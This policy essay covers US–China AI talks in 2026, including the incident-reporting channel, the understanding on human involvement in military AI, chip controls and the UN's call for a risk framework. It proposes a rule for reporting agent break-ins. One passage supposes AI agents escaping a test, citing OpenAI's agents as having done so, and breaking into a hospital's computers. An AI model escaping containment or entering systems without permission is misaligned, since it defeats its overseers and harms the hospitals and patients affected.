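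In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI, but expectations were low. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that officials would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The United States and China did not fully settle even the name of the technology. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The United States announced a regular dialogue on SI and a channel for "SI incidents", while China described the same dialogue and channel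 as being for AI. The difference is probably harmless, but a government that wanted to avoid reporting a break-in by an ordinary AI travel agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent.

A larger gap is that, as Berkowitz notes, nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's agents escape a test, as OpenAI's did, and break into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A useful rule would require each government to notify the other within hours of learning that agents in its country have entered a system in the other country without permission. The notifying government would name the affected systems and say whether the agents had stopped. China could check much of this against the hospital's own records, so this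 rule needs less verification than most.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led preparations for the channel, set out further plans on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each side understand the other's tests, but it would not let either side run them.

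Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions, one covering "any military decisions" and one under which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone strike on a single car falls under the first but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each target or one who switched the system on that morning. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

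The understanding would support the limit on machines deciding to kill, which protects human dignity, but compliance would be extremely hard to verify. The wreckage of a missile doesn't show whether a person approved the launch. The evidence would be in command records, which armies guard more closely than almost anything else. Each side would have to rely on intelligence, or hope that its rival's generals also dislike giving up control.

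Trump and Xi still disagree on AI regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). It is hard to tell from these statements what either government would accept in a treaty. Xi did not mention inspectors in Chinese data centres when he called for cooperation, and Trump agreed to the incident channel despite his reluctance to add guardrails.

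Competition over chips also affects verification. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. If the two countries rely more on separate chips, a security feature that only one side's manufacturers install will be less useful, and inspectors will have more need for taps and sensors that work with any chip.

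In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a pact with Japan, South Korea and others that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. It sets no limits on what agents may do, and China is not a member. Its members could still help with verification, because countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment know who buys them. But if they use that knowledge only to hold China back, China will have little reason to accept a chip register based on it.

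### The UN's new deadline and the old one

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes everyone. At its first session in July, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities and said he hoped the talks would lead to concrete action, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, adds that countries could begin by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents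 and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should answer for their products as aircraft makers do, and he repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

The timetable is tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke. A November 2027 deadline for a framework would fall about six months after the next session of the Global Dialogue. AFP describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

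The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not reached one, and none of these talks is due to produce one in time. Trump and Xi plan to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. The year will therefore end without a published trigger for the incident channel or a published text of the military understanding.

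Guterres's framework would differ from the earlier demand in substance as well as coming a year late, because it is about managing risks, and governments could complete it without agreeing on a single prohibition. The framework could still help, because a later prohibition would need common tests and incident reports to work.

### Two powers or every country

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries where the leading developers are based, and both have intelligence services that can do some of the checking. With only two parties, each also knows whose restraint it is getting in return for its own. If each member of an agreement independently has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheats is about 2% with two members and about 85% with 190. A universal treaty can survive some cheating, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty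 has, but only if the cheats can't do much harm or the other members respond.

A deal between two governments leaves out other countries, which matters more for agents than for missiles. A criminal in a third country can download an open-weight model, and a company there can run agents that deal with American and Chinese systems every day. Two rivals might also agree on a limit that suits only them, such as a ban on attacking each other's hospitals that doesn't protect hospitals elsewhere.

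Countries outside the leading pair want access to AI as well as protection. In Bridgetown, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A universal agreement could offer such access in return for inspection, much as the nuclear treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology. Shared pools would also be easier to inspect than scattered private ones, because the members could agree on monitoring before installing any chips.

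A universal agreement would have broad consent, but it risks being vague, as UNESCO's recommendation is. A narrow agreement can be precise, but it has to cover something that both powers want to prevent and can observe. Accidental break-ins into computer systems by AI agents meet these conditions better than the behavior covered by most other proposed limits, because neither government gains from a hospital shutting down by mistake and the victim will usually notice.

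It therefore makes sense for the United States and China to start with a rule on reporting such break-ins, and for the UN to work on the common tests and definitions that a wider agreement would need. The two countries should publish the criteria for when an incident must be reported through their channel, and let other states join on the same terms. Otherwise, if an AI agent from either country broke into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, neither government would have to tell Kenya.
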